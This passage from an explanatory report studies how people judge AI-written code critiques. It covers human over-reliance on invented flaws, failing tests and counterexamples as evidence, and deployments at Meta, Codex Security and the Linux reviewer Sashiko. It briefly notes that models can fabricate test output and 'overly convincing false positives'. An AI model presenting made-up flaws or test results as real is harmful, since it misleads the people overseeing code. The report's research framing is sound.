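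Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they called the AI's figure wrong. These participants called fewer figures wrong, so they accepted more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. The effect was small, but it suggests that a rating form could bias the results by requiring extra work for one answer. A form that asks raters to justify every critique they dismiss, but lets them accept one with a click, would probably lead them to accept more invented flaws.

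#### Grades that are too harsh

Unlike a figure in a table, a critique is always unfavourable, so the direction of a mistake may matter. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, next to a list marking each of the five answers right or wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and the others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too generous. They randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or an algorithm, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

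When the suggested grade was three points too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points if it was labeled as an algorithm's. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague figure. Teachers who saw the algorithm label left roughly half of the error in place, although they could have worked out the fair grade by counting the right answers. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

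Calling a harsh grade the work of an AI made teachers a little less likely to correct it. But teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the suggestion was generous, 1.93 points away when it was attributed to a colleague and 1.81 when it was attributed to an algorithm. The result therefore doesn't mean that people accept harsh grades more readily than generous ones.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of that effect to the teachers' view of the algorithm's ability and responsibility. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the effect, because the teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade, and rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both cases. The algorithm gave no reasons for its grade, and Goulas and colleagues suggest varying the amount of explanation in future experiments.

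#### When research makes things worse

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept less wrong advice when they check it more. They had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. For each question, participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and updated their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

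Participants' research increased their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though they moved further towards it when it was right. The pattern also held for a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for nearly every question they got right. Final accuracy was 74%, about what they would have scored by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. Another group, which also received a GPT-4-written list of points to research, got 73%, as did ten people who researched the questions without AI.

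Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. The same could happen with a critique such as the two-dot complaint. A rater who looks it up will learn that two dots do move up a folder, that attackers do use the trick and that the password file is a common target, but none of this shows whether the program sanitizes the path first.

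The experiment tested answers, not critiques, and the published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026) warns that finding no benefit from the simple aids it tried shows little about scalable oversight in general. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis, people who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong.

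### Who accepts more

**Expertise.** Knowing the work helps people reject bad comments. In the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, a project's most active contributors replied that the code was intentional 29% of the time and accepted the comment 19% of the time. Less active contributors did so 17% and 32% of the time. Newcomers can rarely say that the team decided something on purpose. These figures cover only threads that stayed open. Active contributors also closed 78% of the resolved Copilot threads in the comparison, but this is their share of all closures and doesn't show how often they accept comments.

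General education and technical confidence may not help people resist false critiques. In the harsh-grade experiment, the algorithm's label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, and little or no effect on other teachers. Some of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the differences between groups are tentative.

Expertise also helps only on topics a person knows. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had done better than people or the chatbot alone, and concluded that people probably answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest. A rater who does this would reject false critiques on familiar topics and accept them on others, and fewer critiques would fall within the rater's knowledge as models get better.

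**Attitude to AI.** A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants about their views on AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. The Greek teachers on average leaned against letting AI grade, but still left more of its harsh error in place. Goulas and colleagues did not report whether the more sceptical teachers resisted this error better.

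Teaching people to be suspicious may not work either. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module, describes a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy course did not significantly reduce students' over-reliance and made them ignore correct recommendations more often.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more right ones. Participants chose their own pace, so conscientious people may have been slower. On average, they spent as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), which suggests that errors did not make them slow down. Beck and colleagues also cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who found that people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had little time to decide. But the freelancers had 20 minutes per question and still grew more confident in wrong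 answers, so extra time helps only if people spend it on something that could refute the claim.

### After repeated false alarms

Accepting an invented flaw spoils one label. Seeing many can spoil later labels too, if the judge stops checking and misses a real flaw.

In the invented code-review example with a 20-minute check, the critic's reports were worth checking only if at least 43% of them were right. A sensible judge would therefore ignore a critic that reports 80% of real flaws but is right only 30% of the time, and would gain nothing from its coverage. A critic that reports half of the real flaws but is right 60% of the time is worth reading.

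Judges have to guess a critic's precision from the flags they have seen. If 60% of flags are right and errors are independent, about one judge in 16 will see three false flags at the start and may give up on a useful critic.

The evidence that people give up on tools that make mistakes is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms do better than people. Trębacz and colleagues write that users bypass a noisy tool, but publish no figures on how many developers did so.

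Beck and colleagues tested the effect of early mistakes and found no effect. Half of their participants began with three wrong figures and the other half with three right ones, and the two groups treated the remaining seven tables alike. Participants may already have had firm views about AI, or they may have judged each table afresh. The researchers also describe no feedback after each table, so people who missed the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less. A developer who spends 20 minutes looking for a bug that doesn't exist does learn that the comment was wrong, and may see dozens of such comments in a month instead of three in one sitting. None of these studies followed the same developers for long enough to see whether they stopped reading the comments.

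Showing critiques only on request might limit the harm from false or trivial ones. Sun and colleagues found that comments were more likely to lead to changes when a developer had asked for the review, although developers may ask mainly when they expect problems.

Raters may rely too much on a critic that starts well. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021) in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. A rater who first sees ten correct critiques may accept an invented eleventh without checking it.

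## How a failing test or counterexample proves a flaw

Judges accept invented flaws partly because they have only the critic's word for what the work does. When the work is a program, the critic can run it and show them the result. A *test* is a short piece of code that gives a program an input and compares the output with the expected output. If the two differ, the test fails, and judges can see the failure without following any argument about its cause.

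### From suspicion to evidence

To support its complaint about the "/safedir" program, a critic would take five steps:

1. State a hypothesis that a run could contradict. Here, it is that the function opens files in any folder whose name merely begins with "/safedir".
2. Pick an input that would reveal the flaw, such as "/safedir_backup/notes.txt".
3. Write down the expected result. The task says that the function must not give access to files outside "/safedir", so it should refuse.
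4. Run the function on that input.
5. Give the judge the input, the expected result and the actual result, along with the test so that anyone can repeat the run.

The expected result should come before the run, because a critic that already knows the output can find a reason to call almost any output wrong. In Python, the test might look like this:

```python
import os
from answer import get_file_object

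def test_neighbouring_folder():
    os.makedirs("/safedir_backup", exist_ok=True)
    with open("/safedir_backup/notes.txt", "w") as f:
        f.write("private")

    try:
        result = get_file_object("/safedir_backup/notes.txt")
    except Exception:
        result = None    # any error counts as a refusal

    assert result is None, "expected a refusal, got: " + result.read()
```

The test creates a file outside the permitted folder and then asks the function for it. The task doesn't say how the function should refuse, so the test accepts either an error or None, Python's value for "nothing". On GPT-4's program, a testing tool would report something like this:

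```
FAILED test_neighbouring_folder
AssertionError: expected a refusal, got: private
```

(OpenAI's published listing breaks off before the line that opens the file, so this output assumes that the missing line opens the requested path.)

A judge can understand the report without knowing much Python. The function should have refused, but it returned a file containing the word "private" from outside the folder, where the test had put it. The judge should still check which line of the test failed. The test will also fail if the computer doesn't let it create a folder at the top level of the disk, which has nothing to do with the function.

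A test can pass for the wrong reason too. Without the lines that create notes.txt, the function would look for a missing file, Python would raise an error, and the test would count that as a refusal. A function that refused every request would also pass, so a careful critic adds a second test that checks that files inside "/safedir" do open. Because a language model can make up a test's output as easily as it can make up a flaw, the judge should get the output from the system that ran the test, not from the critic's description.

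### What the run leaves to the judge

The run proves that this version of the program returned a file from outside the folder when given this path. The judge still has to decide whether that makes the program flawed.

The expected result is easy to confirm here because the task rules out access to outside files, but it is harder to confirm for symlinks. A critic could write a test that puts a link inside "/safedir" to a file elsewhere, and GPT-4's program would fail it. Perry and colleagues, who wrote the task, rated a solution only partially secure if it stopped two-dot paths or symlinks but not both. But the task doesn't mention links, and a judge might think that an administrator who puts a link in the folder wants it to work.

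The judge also has to ask whether the input can occur. The test created "/safedir_backup" itself, and on a server with no such folder the flaw does no harm until somebody makes one. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, build this condition into their definition of a counterexample. They treat a claim as a rule that any input x which meets the conditions H also makes the proposition P true. A counterexample is an input x\* for which

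H(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false

In a programming contest, a script can check H because the problem statement lists the limits on the input. Ordinary programs rarely come with such a list, so the judge has to know who calls the function and what they might send it.

Finally, the run doesn't show how much the failure matters, because the test output would be the same whether the neighbouring folder held lunch menus or medical records.

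### A wrong test that fails just as visibly

Suppose that the critic believes the false two-dot complaint and writes a test for it:

```python
def test_two_dot_path_is_blocked():
    result = get_file_object("/safedir/../etc/passwd")
    assert result is None
```

This test fails on GPT-4's program, although the program blocks the two-dot path. The program refuses by raising an error, and the test demands None. Nothing in the task requires None, but it is a natural thing for a critic to expect, since one of Perry and colleagues' participants got a function from the AI assistant that refused in just that way. The report would look like this:

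```
FAILED test_two_dot_path_is_blocked
NameError: name 'FileAccessError' is not defined
```

A judge who reads only the first line sees that a security test with an alarming name failed, and will probably accept the invented flaw. The second line shows that an error stopped the function before it returned a file. The test would pass if it allowed for errors as the earlier test does.

Although the test is wrong, the second line also reveals a smaller, real defect, different from the one in the test's name. GPT-4's program tries to raise an error called FileAccessError, which Python doesn't have and the published part of the program never defines. Unless the missing part does, the program refuses outside files only because it crashes while trying to raise that error.

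Wrong tests can also mislead AI systems. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) gave five coding models example inputs with expected outputs. On both sets of function-writing tasks, every model was less accurate when the expected outputs were wrong than when they were right. So if a developer passes a critic's wrong test to a coding assistant, the assistant may change working code to satisfy it.

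### Knowing the right answer

Software testers call the source of a test's correct result an *oracle*, and the difficulty of getting one the *test-oracle problem*. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) calls this problem one of the most significant challenges in software testing, because developers often have no detailed specification and must check outputs by hand. A critic that writes its own expected results acts as its own oracle, so it can be wrong about the correct result as well as about the code.

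A critic doesn't need to know everything the program should do. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only a partial oracle, which determines whether a given test should have passed or failed on a given version of the program. It acknowledges that two engineers may disagree about this, as they might in a case involving symlinks.

Crashes are the easiest partial oracle to use, since hardly anyone wants a program to crash. But in the "/safedir" program, an error is an acceptable way to refuse, so a critic that reported every error as a bug would raise a false alarm each time the function correctly refused this way.

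Another way is to state a property that should hold for every input. Any file the "/safedir" function returns, for instance, must be inside "/safedir" after following all links. The critic can then try thousands of paths without working out the right answer for each. *Metamorphic testing* instead checks a relation between results. The paths "/safedir/a.txt" and "/safedir/./a.txt" name the same file, so the function should treat them alike. This check can expose an inconsistency, but it can't show that either result is right, because a function that wrongly refused both paths would pass.

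*Differential testing* compares a program with a second one, so it doesn't need a stated rule. The critic writes a slow but simple version, runs both on many inputs and reports any disagreement. Sinha and colleagues asked language models to find inputs that broke faulty contest programs by generating random inputs and comparing the results with those of a simple program the models wrote themselves. On average, 35% of the attempts ended with a wrong counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's own comparison program was at fault. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a real counterexample for 8.3% of the faulty programs, but its comparison program led to a false one for 32%. A judge who saw only o3-mini's reported disagreements would have received about four false demonstrations for every true one.

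DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1% when it could compare against the official solution. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore have their AI agent propose only an input, never the expected output. The input counts as a counterexample if it meets the problem's rules, the official solution handles it correctly and the program under attack fails on it.

Even with an official solution, the code that compares answers can be wrong. It can accept bad answers or, like the None test, reject a valid answer that differs from the official one. Shi and colleagues' agent checks its own tools for both kinds of error and repairs them before it tries to break anyone's program. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. Code review is harder because there is usually no official solution to run.

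If the code has an earlier version, the critic can run the same test before and after the change. A test that passes before and fails after shows that the change altered the behaviour, though the author may have meant it to. The same method works for a proposed repair. If somebody adds the missing slash to GPT-4's path check, the None test still fails but the neighbouring-folder test now passes, which is good evidence that the critic blamed the right line for that failure.

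### Counterexamples and proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians have long refuted general claims with single counterexamples. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives the classic example of the claim that all continuous functions are differentiable, meaning that every unbroken curve has a definite slope at each point. The function f(x) = |x| refutes it. Its graph is an unbroken V, but the slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so there is no single slope at zero. A reader can check this in a minute without knowing how anyone thought of it. Because the claim covers all continuous functions, it doesn't matter whether this one could occur in practice.

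A computer can check harder counterexamples. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, checks each finished proof with a core program that *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls a trusted kernel. A judge who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the proof. Unlike a test, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. In the pipeline of *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), a language model translates the question into that statement, and a bad translation is like a wrong test. Li and colleagues collected 3,000 unprovable Lean statements that came from translating correct theorems. Their model proved counterexamples to 313 of them within nine attempts at each. Those counterexamples validly refute the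 translations, but the original theorems are still correct. A judge told only that "Lean has verified a counterexample" could therefore reject a correct theorem.

Researchers can also misstate the target that a counterexample must meet. Li and colleagues thank a reader for pointing out such an error in their work. They also warn that their model sometimes proves that a counterexample exists without using the one it had proposed, so the example shown to a judge could be wrong even though the proof is right.

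### One failure against many passes

A program is correct if it gives the right result for every valid input, so one failure on a valid input proves it incorrect. A passing test confirms only that the program works on the inputs tried. If one input in 10,000 triggers a flaw, 1,000 random tests will all pass about 90% of the time. Random paths would almost never begin with "/safedir" followed by another letter, so random testing could run for a very long time without finding the folder-name flaw, while an attacker would try such a path on purpose.

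According to *Codehacks* (2025), competitors on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, can earn points by finding an input that breaks a rival's program after it has passed the site's predefined tests. Shi and colleagues measured how often tests accept wrong programs, using 1,000 contest problems with ordinary scoring. The tests in one widely used collection, CodeContests, accepted about 24% of the wrong programs. A newer collection accepted about 14%, and adding their agent's targeted inputs to it cut that to about 4%.

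A participant in Perry and colleagues' study had the AI assistant write a C function that formats numbers with commas. The participant's tests didn't reveal that the function reserved too little memory for its result or that it mishandled very large numbers.

The asymmetry also applies to repairs. If a developer follows CriticGPT's advice and switches to commonpath, the neighbouring-folder test will pass, but a symlink will still lead out of the folder. Similarly, a critic that tries several inputs without finding a failure has not shown that the suspected flaw is absent.

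### Flaws that no run can show

Some serious flaws do not show in the output. Perry and colleagues also asked participants to write a function that signs messages with a secret key. The most common mistake among those with the AI assistant was choosing a software library with an unsafe source of random numbers. The resulting signatures look normal. One participant wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted an insecure answer. The best evidence here is a quotation from the documentation, which often stated outright that the libraries the assistant suggested were insecure.

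A run also can't show that a program will never finish, since it might finish after the judge stops waiting. The critic can show only that the program exceeded a time limit, and the judge must decide whether the limit was fair. Flaws that depend on two events happening at the same moment may not appear in a hundred runs. Confusing names, duplicated code and misleading comments don't change what a program does, so running it won't reveal them. Outside programming and mathematics, there is usually nothing to run, so a critic that finds a summary misleading has to point to the source.

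### How well models write counterexamples

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured whether models can produce this kind of evidence. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a faulty contest program and asked for one input that would expose the fault. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) asked for engineering software tests that accept a correct program and reject every faulty version in a set.

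| Study | Task | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sinha and colleagues | Break a faulty contest program | o3-mini, 8.9% |
| Yang, Kuang and colleagues | Break a faulty contest program with one input | Qwen3-32B, 43.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | Break a faulty program that had passed weaker tests | DeepSeek V3.2, 64.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Disprove a textbook claim in Lean within nine attempts | Their own model, 28.5% |
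| *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* | Write tests that accept correct code and reject all faulty versions | Claude Opus 5, 64.6% |

The rise from 8.9% to 64.8% on contest programs doesn't measure progress, because the studies tested different things. Sinha and colleagues discarded programs that random inputs could break, favoured ones that had wrongly passed the contest's own tests, and left out programs that were merely slow. Shi and colleagues counted programs that were too slow or used too much memory, and their agent could run code and refine its attempts. The models in the first two rows also date from early 2025. Li and colleagues concede that their benchmark contains inaccuracies, so some of its claims may have no counterexample, in which case their score is an underestimate.

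A model that writes programs well may still be bad at breaking them. o3-mini could rarely break faulty solutions to a set of problems, although Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that it could solve about 49% of those problems. Showing it the correct solution raised its success only to 9.3%. In the engineering study, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote more correct functions than Claude Opus 5 (87.1% against 78.8%) but fewer successful tests (49.9% against 64.6%). Time to reason helps a lot. In Shi and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V3.2's success fell from 64.8% to 23.8% when they turned off its reasoning mode.

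In 2025, people were far better than models at targeted attacks. Two expert contestants, working on 20 of Yang, Kuang and colleagues' problems, exposed 93.3% of the faults with a single input each. Models did much better when they could try many inputs. Twenty inputs that Qwen3-32B wrote without seeing any faulty program exposed 95.7% of a larger collection of faulty programs, close to the experts' 97.2%. So a critic that can't find a decisive input may still find a failure by trying varied inputs, if it has a reliable oracle for all of them.

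A judge can also use these success rates to decide how to treat a flag that comes without a test. Suppose that half of a critic's flags are right, and that it can write a valid failing test for 44% of the real flaws and none of the invented ones. If it tries and fails, the chance that the flag is right drops from 50% to about 36%. The judge then has a reason to look at other flags first, but dismissing every flag without a test would discard 56% of the real flaws.

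## What happens when AI findings come with tests

A failing test can help a judge in two ways. The judge can look at the test, or the critic can drop any suspected flaw for which it can't write a failing test. Dropping these helps even if the judge never sees a test, because fewer invented flaws reach the judge.

The invented critic from the section on measurement shows how different the two effects can be. It raises 60 right flags and 40 wrong ones with explanations, and judges accept 90% of the right flags and 70% of the wrong ones. Suppose it can write a failing test for half of its right flags, and for a tenth of its wrong flags it can write a test that fails because it expects the wrong result. Suppose also that judges who see a test still accept 90% of right flags but only 25% of wrong ones.

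| What judges receive | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 flags, no tests | 54 | 28 |
| All 100 flags, tests shown where they exist | 54 | 26 |
| Only the 34 flags with tests, tests hidden | 27 | 3 |
| Only the 34 flags with tests, tests shown | 27 | 1 |

Filtering removes almost all the accepted wrong flags, but also half of the accepted right ones. Showing the tests without filtering achieves little because 36 of the 40 wrong flags have no test, though a judge who treated a missing test as a warning would do some of the filtering. To separate the effects of filtering and showing tests, a study would have to compare all four versions. None of the studies below did so, but some come closer than others.

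### People judging code

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied TiCoder, an assistant that asks the user about tests before it shows any code. A language model writes several programs for the same request, along with some tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, picks the test that splits the programs most evenly, and asks the user whether the test's expected result is right. It then removes the programs that conflict with the answer. For example, if the user wants to recognise exactly two lowercase sequences joined by an underscore, TiCoder might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the user says no, TiCoder removes every program that accepts it.

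Fifteen people, most of them PhD students, did three short Python tasks with a limit of 15 minutes each. Every task came with one correct program and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5. Participants had to find the correct program or say that there was none, and they could run the code themselves. Each person used a different version of the assistant for each task.

| Version | Right answers | Seconds | Mental workload (0–100) |
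| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five programs, no tests | 40% | 328 | 45 |
| User confirms or rejects two tests | 84% | 284 | 28 |
| User supplies the expected results | 64% | 254 | 30 |

The accuracy gain from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and so were both reductions in workload. The other accuracy gain and the differences in time were not. Fakhoury and colleagues don't report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. But on the first task, three people who weren't given tests each chose a different wrong program. Two of them had written their own tests, none of which revealed the bug.

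Participants who used tests also had fewer programs to choose from, since their answers removed one or two wrong ones. If the mistakes of people without tests had been spread evenly over the wrong options, removing one or two would have raised accuracy from 40% to between 45% and 53%. The actual gain was much larger, so the tests probably also helped people think about the task. On one task, people without tests struggled even to phrase questions until they had made up an example, whereas the others could point to a test. However, the removed programs may have been the most tempting ones, which could also explain the larger gain. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which looks back on the experiment, calls it small-scale.

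In a task about finding the smallest number missing from a list, everyone who saw a test with the correct expected result of 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 agreed with it. When other participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. Some of those who agreed may therefore have been deferring to the test, which matters for critics that write their own expected results. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not have caught the error if the expected result had been 3. But in another task, both tests had wrong expected results, and everyone who had to confirm or reject them rejected both. A mistake in confirming or rejecting a test is serious because it removes every correct program.

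Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, did not filter the AI's suggestions. Their editor shows the value of each variable next to the code and updates it after every edit, so people can see what a program does without adding print statements or pressing a button. Eight people used this display. Nine others used the same editor without it and could run the code in the usual way. Most of the 17 were students. Both groups saw the same five AI suggestions for each of two tasks and had ten minutes per task.

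The first task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string and break ties alphabetically. None of the suggestions did this correctly. Three people without the display submitted a faulty program that they believed was right, which is over-reliance. The second task was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, and two suggestions were correct. Three people without the display ran out of time before working out which suggestions to trust. Ferdowsi and colleagues call this under-reliance, although these people failed to reach a decision rather than rejecting a correct program. Nobody with the display made either kind of error.

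The difference was not significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each). If the three failures on a task had been distributed at random, all three would have been in the group without the display about one time in eight. The recordings are more convincing than the statistics because they show how the mistakes happened. One of the three people who over-relied never ran the code, and the other two each tried only one suggestion and missed the tie in its output. One of those two had picked the suggestion partly because of a comment in it that ties were settled alphabetically, which the code did not do. Five of the eight people with the display found the problem by noticing two pairs with the same count.

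On the dog task, people with the display also spent less of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions (14%, compared with 30% for people without the display) and reported less mental effort. Both groups could run the code, so any benefit came from making the program's behaviour easier to see, as the effort account of over-reliance predicts. But no AI claimed that the code had a flaw in either experiment, so the results apply to critiques only by analogy.

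### Tests written to fail at Meta

The best field data come from Meta. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) posed the challenge of generating a test when a developer submits a change, to catch a fault before the change takes effect. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the company's attempt to do this. They looked for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new, then had to find out whether the developer had intended the difference.

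Meta generated the tests in two ways. The first treats the change as if it were a bug and asks a language model for a test that tells the old and new code apart. The second has a model infer what the change is for and list the bugs it could introduce. The system plants each of those bugs in the old code, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the new code. The first method found a failing test for 4.0% of the changes it tested and the second for 7.9%.

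Most of the failures were false alarms. Engineers read 600 of them and collected the causes:

- The test replaced part of the system with a badly built stand-in.
- The test insisted on details that developers are free to change, such as how often one function calls another or the order of entries in a list.
- The test depended on something that the change had deliberately removed or altered.
- The test system itself had failed, for instance because a web server was down.

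The team turned these patterns into rules that automatically discard failures. It also had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 estimate how likely each failure was to be a real bug. Discarding the lowest-scoring failures cut what people had to read by about 70%. The models were right more than 98% of the time when they called a failure false, but Becker and colleagues point out that nearly all the failures were false anyway. They believe, but can't show, that the filter discarded no real bugs.

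People then chose the most promising cases and contacted 41 engineers in September and October 2025. Eight of them (19.5%) confirmed a bug, and four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures. (One sentence in the paper gives the number of confirmed bugs as seven, but the percentage matches eight.) With so few cases, the long-run confirmation rate could plausibly be from 10% to 34%.

The first message to an engineer left out the test. It described the change in behaviour, such as an expression that used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it. Engineers needed to read the test only if the change surprised them. Becker and colleagues found that people could answer this question much faster than they could understand test code, and engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. Under the invented figures in the section on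 checking effort, a critic that is right 19.5% of the time is worth using if a check takes less than about four minutes. A serious production failure would lose Meta far more than the hour assumed there, so longer checks could be worthwhile, but not for every finding. Becker and colleagues estimate that a question about the order of items in a large data structure takes at least ten times as long to dismiss as one about a true-or-false value, so they would tolerate far fewer false alarms of that kind.

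Here the test is mostly for the critic, which uses it to confirm that the behaviour changed. The engineer gets a short factual claim and supplies the information about what the program was supposed to do. But the 19.5% depends on the engineers' answers. An engineer who mistook a bug for an intended change would have added to the false alarms.

### Searching Python packages for bugs

An agent that tests existing software has no developer at hand to explain what the code is for. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. It read each module's code and documentation, worked out properties that should hold for every input, and wrote tests to search for inputs that break them. When a test failed, the agent had to consider whether the test was at fault and, if so, rewrite it. It reported only the failures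 it still considered genuine.

It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56. Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 50, drawn from the 80% of reports that Claude had scored highest:

| Judgment | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Valid and worth reporting to the maintainers | 16 |
| Valid but not worth reporting | 12 |
| Not a valid bug | 22 |

56% of the sampled reports were valid, and the second group is mostly nitpicks. If every report in the excluded fifth were false, the overall share of valid reports would be about 45%. The two researchers often disagreed before discussing their verdicts (a kappa of 0.31), and they were not experts in most of the packages.

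Maaz and colleagues name unclear intent as a major limitation. For example, the web library requests contains a class called LookupDict, built on Python's standard dictionary. The agent's test showed that the class doesn't behave like a dictionary, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never supposed to. The agent was instructed to test only properties explicitly claimed in the code, and a name can look like such a claim.

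The researchers sent five particularly interesting findings to the packages' developers. Three led to accepted fixes, including one for the numerical library NumPy, where a function that should never return a negative number sometimes did. The researchers submitted a fix for the fourth. The fifth was about a function for calculating the date of Easter, which sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of a difference between calendars, though they agreed it was confusing. So even a report that people had picked by hand relied on a seemingly obvious property that was the wrong test.

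Ranking helped more than the agent's own check. The researchers used what they had learned from the sample to write a stricter scoring guide, had Claude apply it to all 984 reports, and read the 21 that got full marks. Eighteen were valid and 17 were worth reporting. Judging by the sample, the full set contains several hundred valid bugs, so a developer who read only the top reports would see few false alarms but miss most of the bugs.

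In both projects, every report was backed by a failed test, yet 44% of the sampled Python reports were false, as were four in five of the cases that Meta's staff raised with engineers. Reproducing the reported behaviour removes claims about things that never happen, such as the two-dot attack on the "/safedir" program, but only if the critic tests for the harmful result itself. It doesn't remove reports that mistake intended behaviour for a bug.

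### Security findings that the tool reproduces first

That second problem is smaller in security. People may disagree about how a dictionary should behave, but few would defend a program that lets a stranger read its users' files. Requiring a reproduction should therefore screen out more false security reports than false reports of ordinary bugs.

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, a 2026 announcement of a tool that searches code for vulnerabilities, shows the need for tests. Maintainers of open-source projects told OpenAI that they got plenty of vulnerability reports but too many were poor. Anyone with a chatbot can write a report that sounds expert, and a maintainer may have to study the code to find out that the vulnerability isn't real. The effort of writing reports no longer limits their number, but checking each one takes as much work as before.

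Codex Security tries to do part of this work before a person sees the finding. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, it first describes what the project trusts and where an attacker might reach it, then scans for likely problems and tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment. The announcement says that during the test period, false positives fell by more than 50% and findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%.

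These figures come from the vendor and are hard to interpret. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so a fall of half could mean from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%. The tool also changed in other ways during the period, such as how users tell it about their projects, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from reproducing findings. The tool reproduces findings only "where possible", so some reach people without a demonstration. When it succeeds, security teams can get a working demonstration as well as a shorter list, so the effect of filtering is again combined with the effect of seeing a demonstration.

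A strict filter would also hide real vulnerabilities that the tool failed to reproduce, perhaps because the isolated environment lacked some part of the real system. Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code* reports that the tool logs the findings it cannot reproduce so developers can go back to them. This is a sensible compromise, since developers spend no time on the log unless they choose to read it.

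### The Linux kernel's AI reviewer

Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, is an example of what happens without such a step. It reads the patches that developers post to public mailing lists and replies with written comments. Developers began to argue about its value soon after its release in March 2026, and much of the argument was about what to count.

According to the project's documentation, Sashiko, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent changes that developers later had to fix. The documentation describes this as in some sense better than human reviewers, who missed all of those bugs. But the set excludes any bug that reviewers caught before it reached the kernel, so human reviewers would score zero however good they were.

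The figure also measures only recall. The documentation describes false positives as "harder to measure" and puts their rate well within 20%, based on limited manual checks, with most of them in a grey area. In *False positive identification rate*, posted in a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, Paf (2026) defended the test on known bugs as Google's most valuable contribution. Another reader, iabervon, answered that a tool could catch half the bugs and still make the code worse if its other comments led developers to introduce new ones. Iabervon thought people should worry about "overly convincing false positives" as well as noise, instead of assuming, as they tend to, that false comments are harmless because developers will ignore them. Paf, who had never seen Sashiko firmly call something a bug and be wrong, replied that this seemed overblown. In *Everyone insane or what?*, the kernel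 developer pbonzini (2026) wrote that most of the developers he had talked to found the rate acceptable, and that human reviewers also raise false alarms, though people call those questions.

These are impressions from the tool's users, who would not notice a convincing false positive. Neither side had data on what developers did after a wrong comment.

The maintainers disagreed about the unit of measurement as well. As bexelbie (2026) recounts in *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of reviewing memory-management code and cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews with a real bug in them, not the share of comments that were right. (Stoakes was not hostile to the tool. In an earlier exchange with Gushchin (2026), who had announced it, he wrote that he was off to fix bugs that it had found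 in his own patches.)

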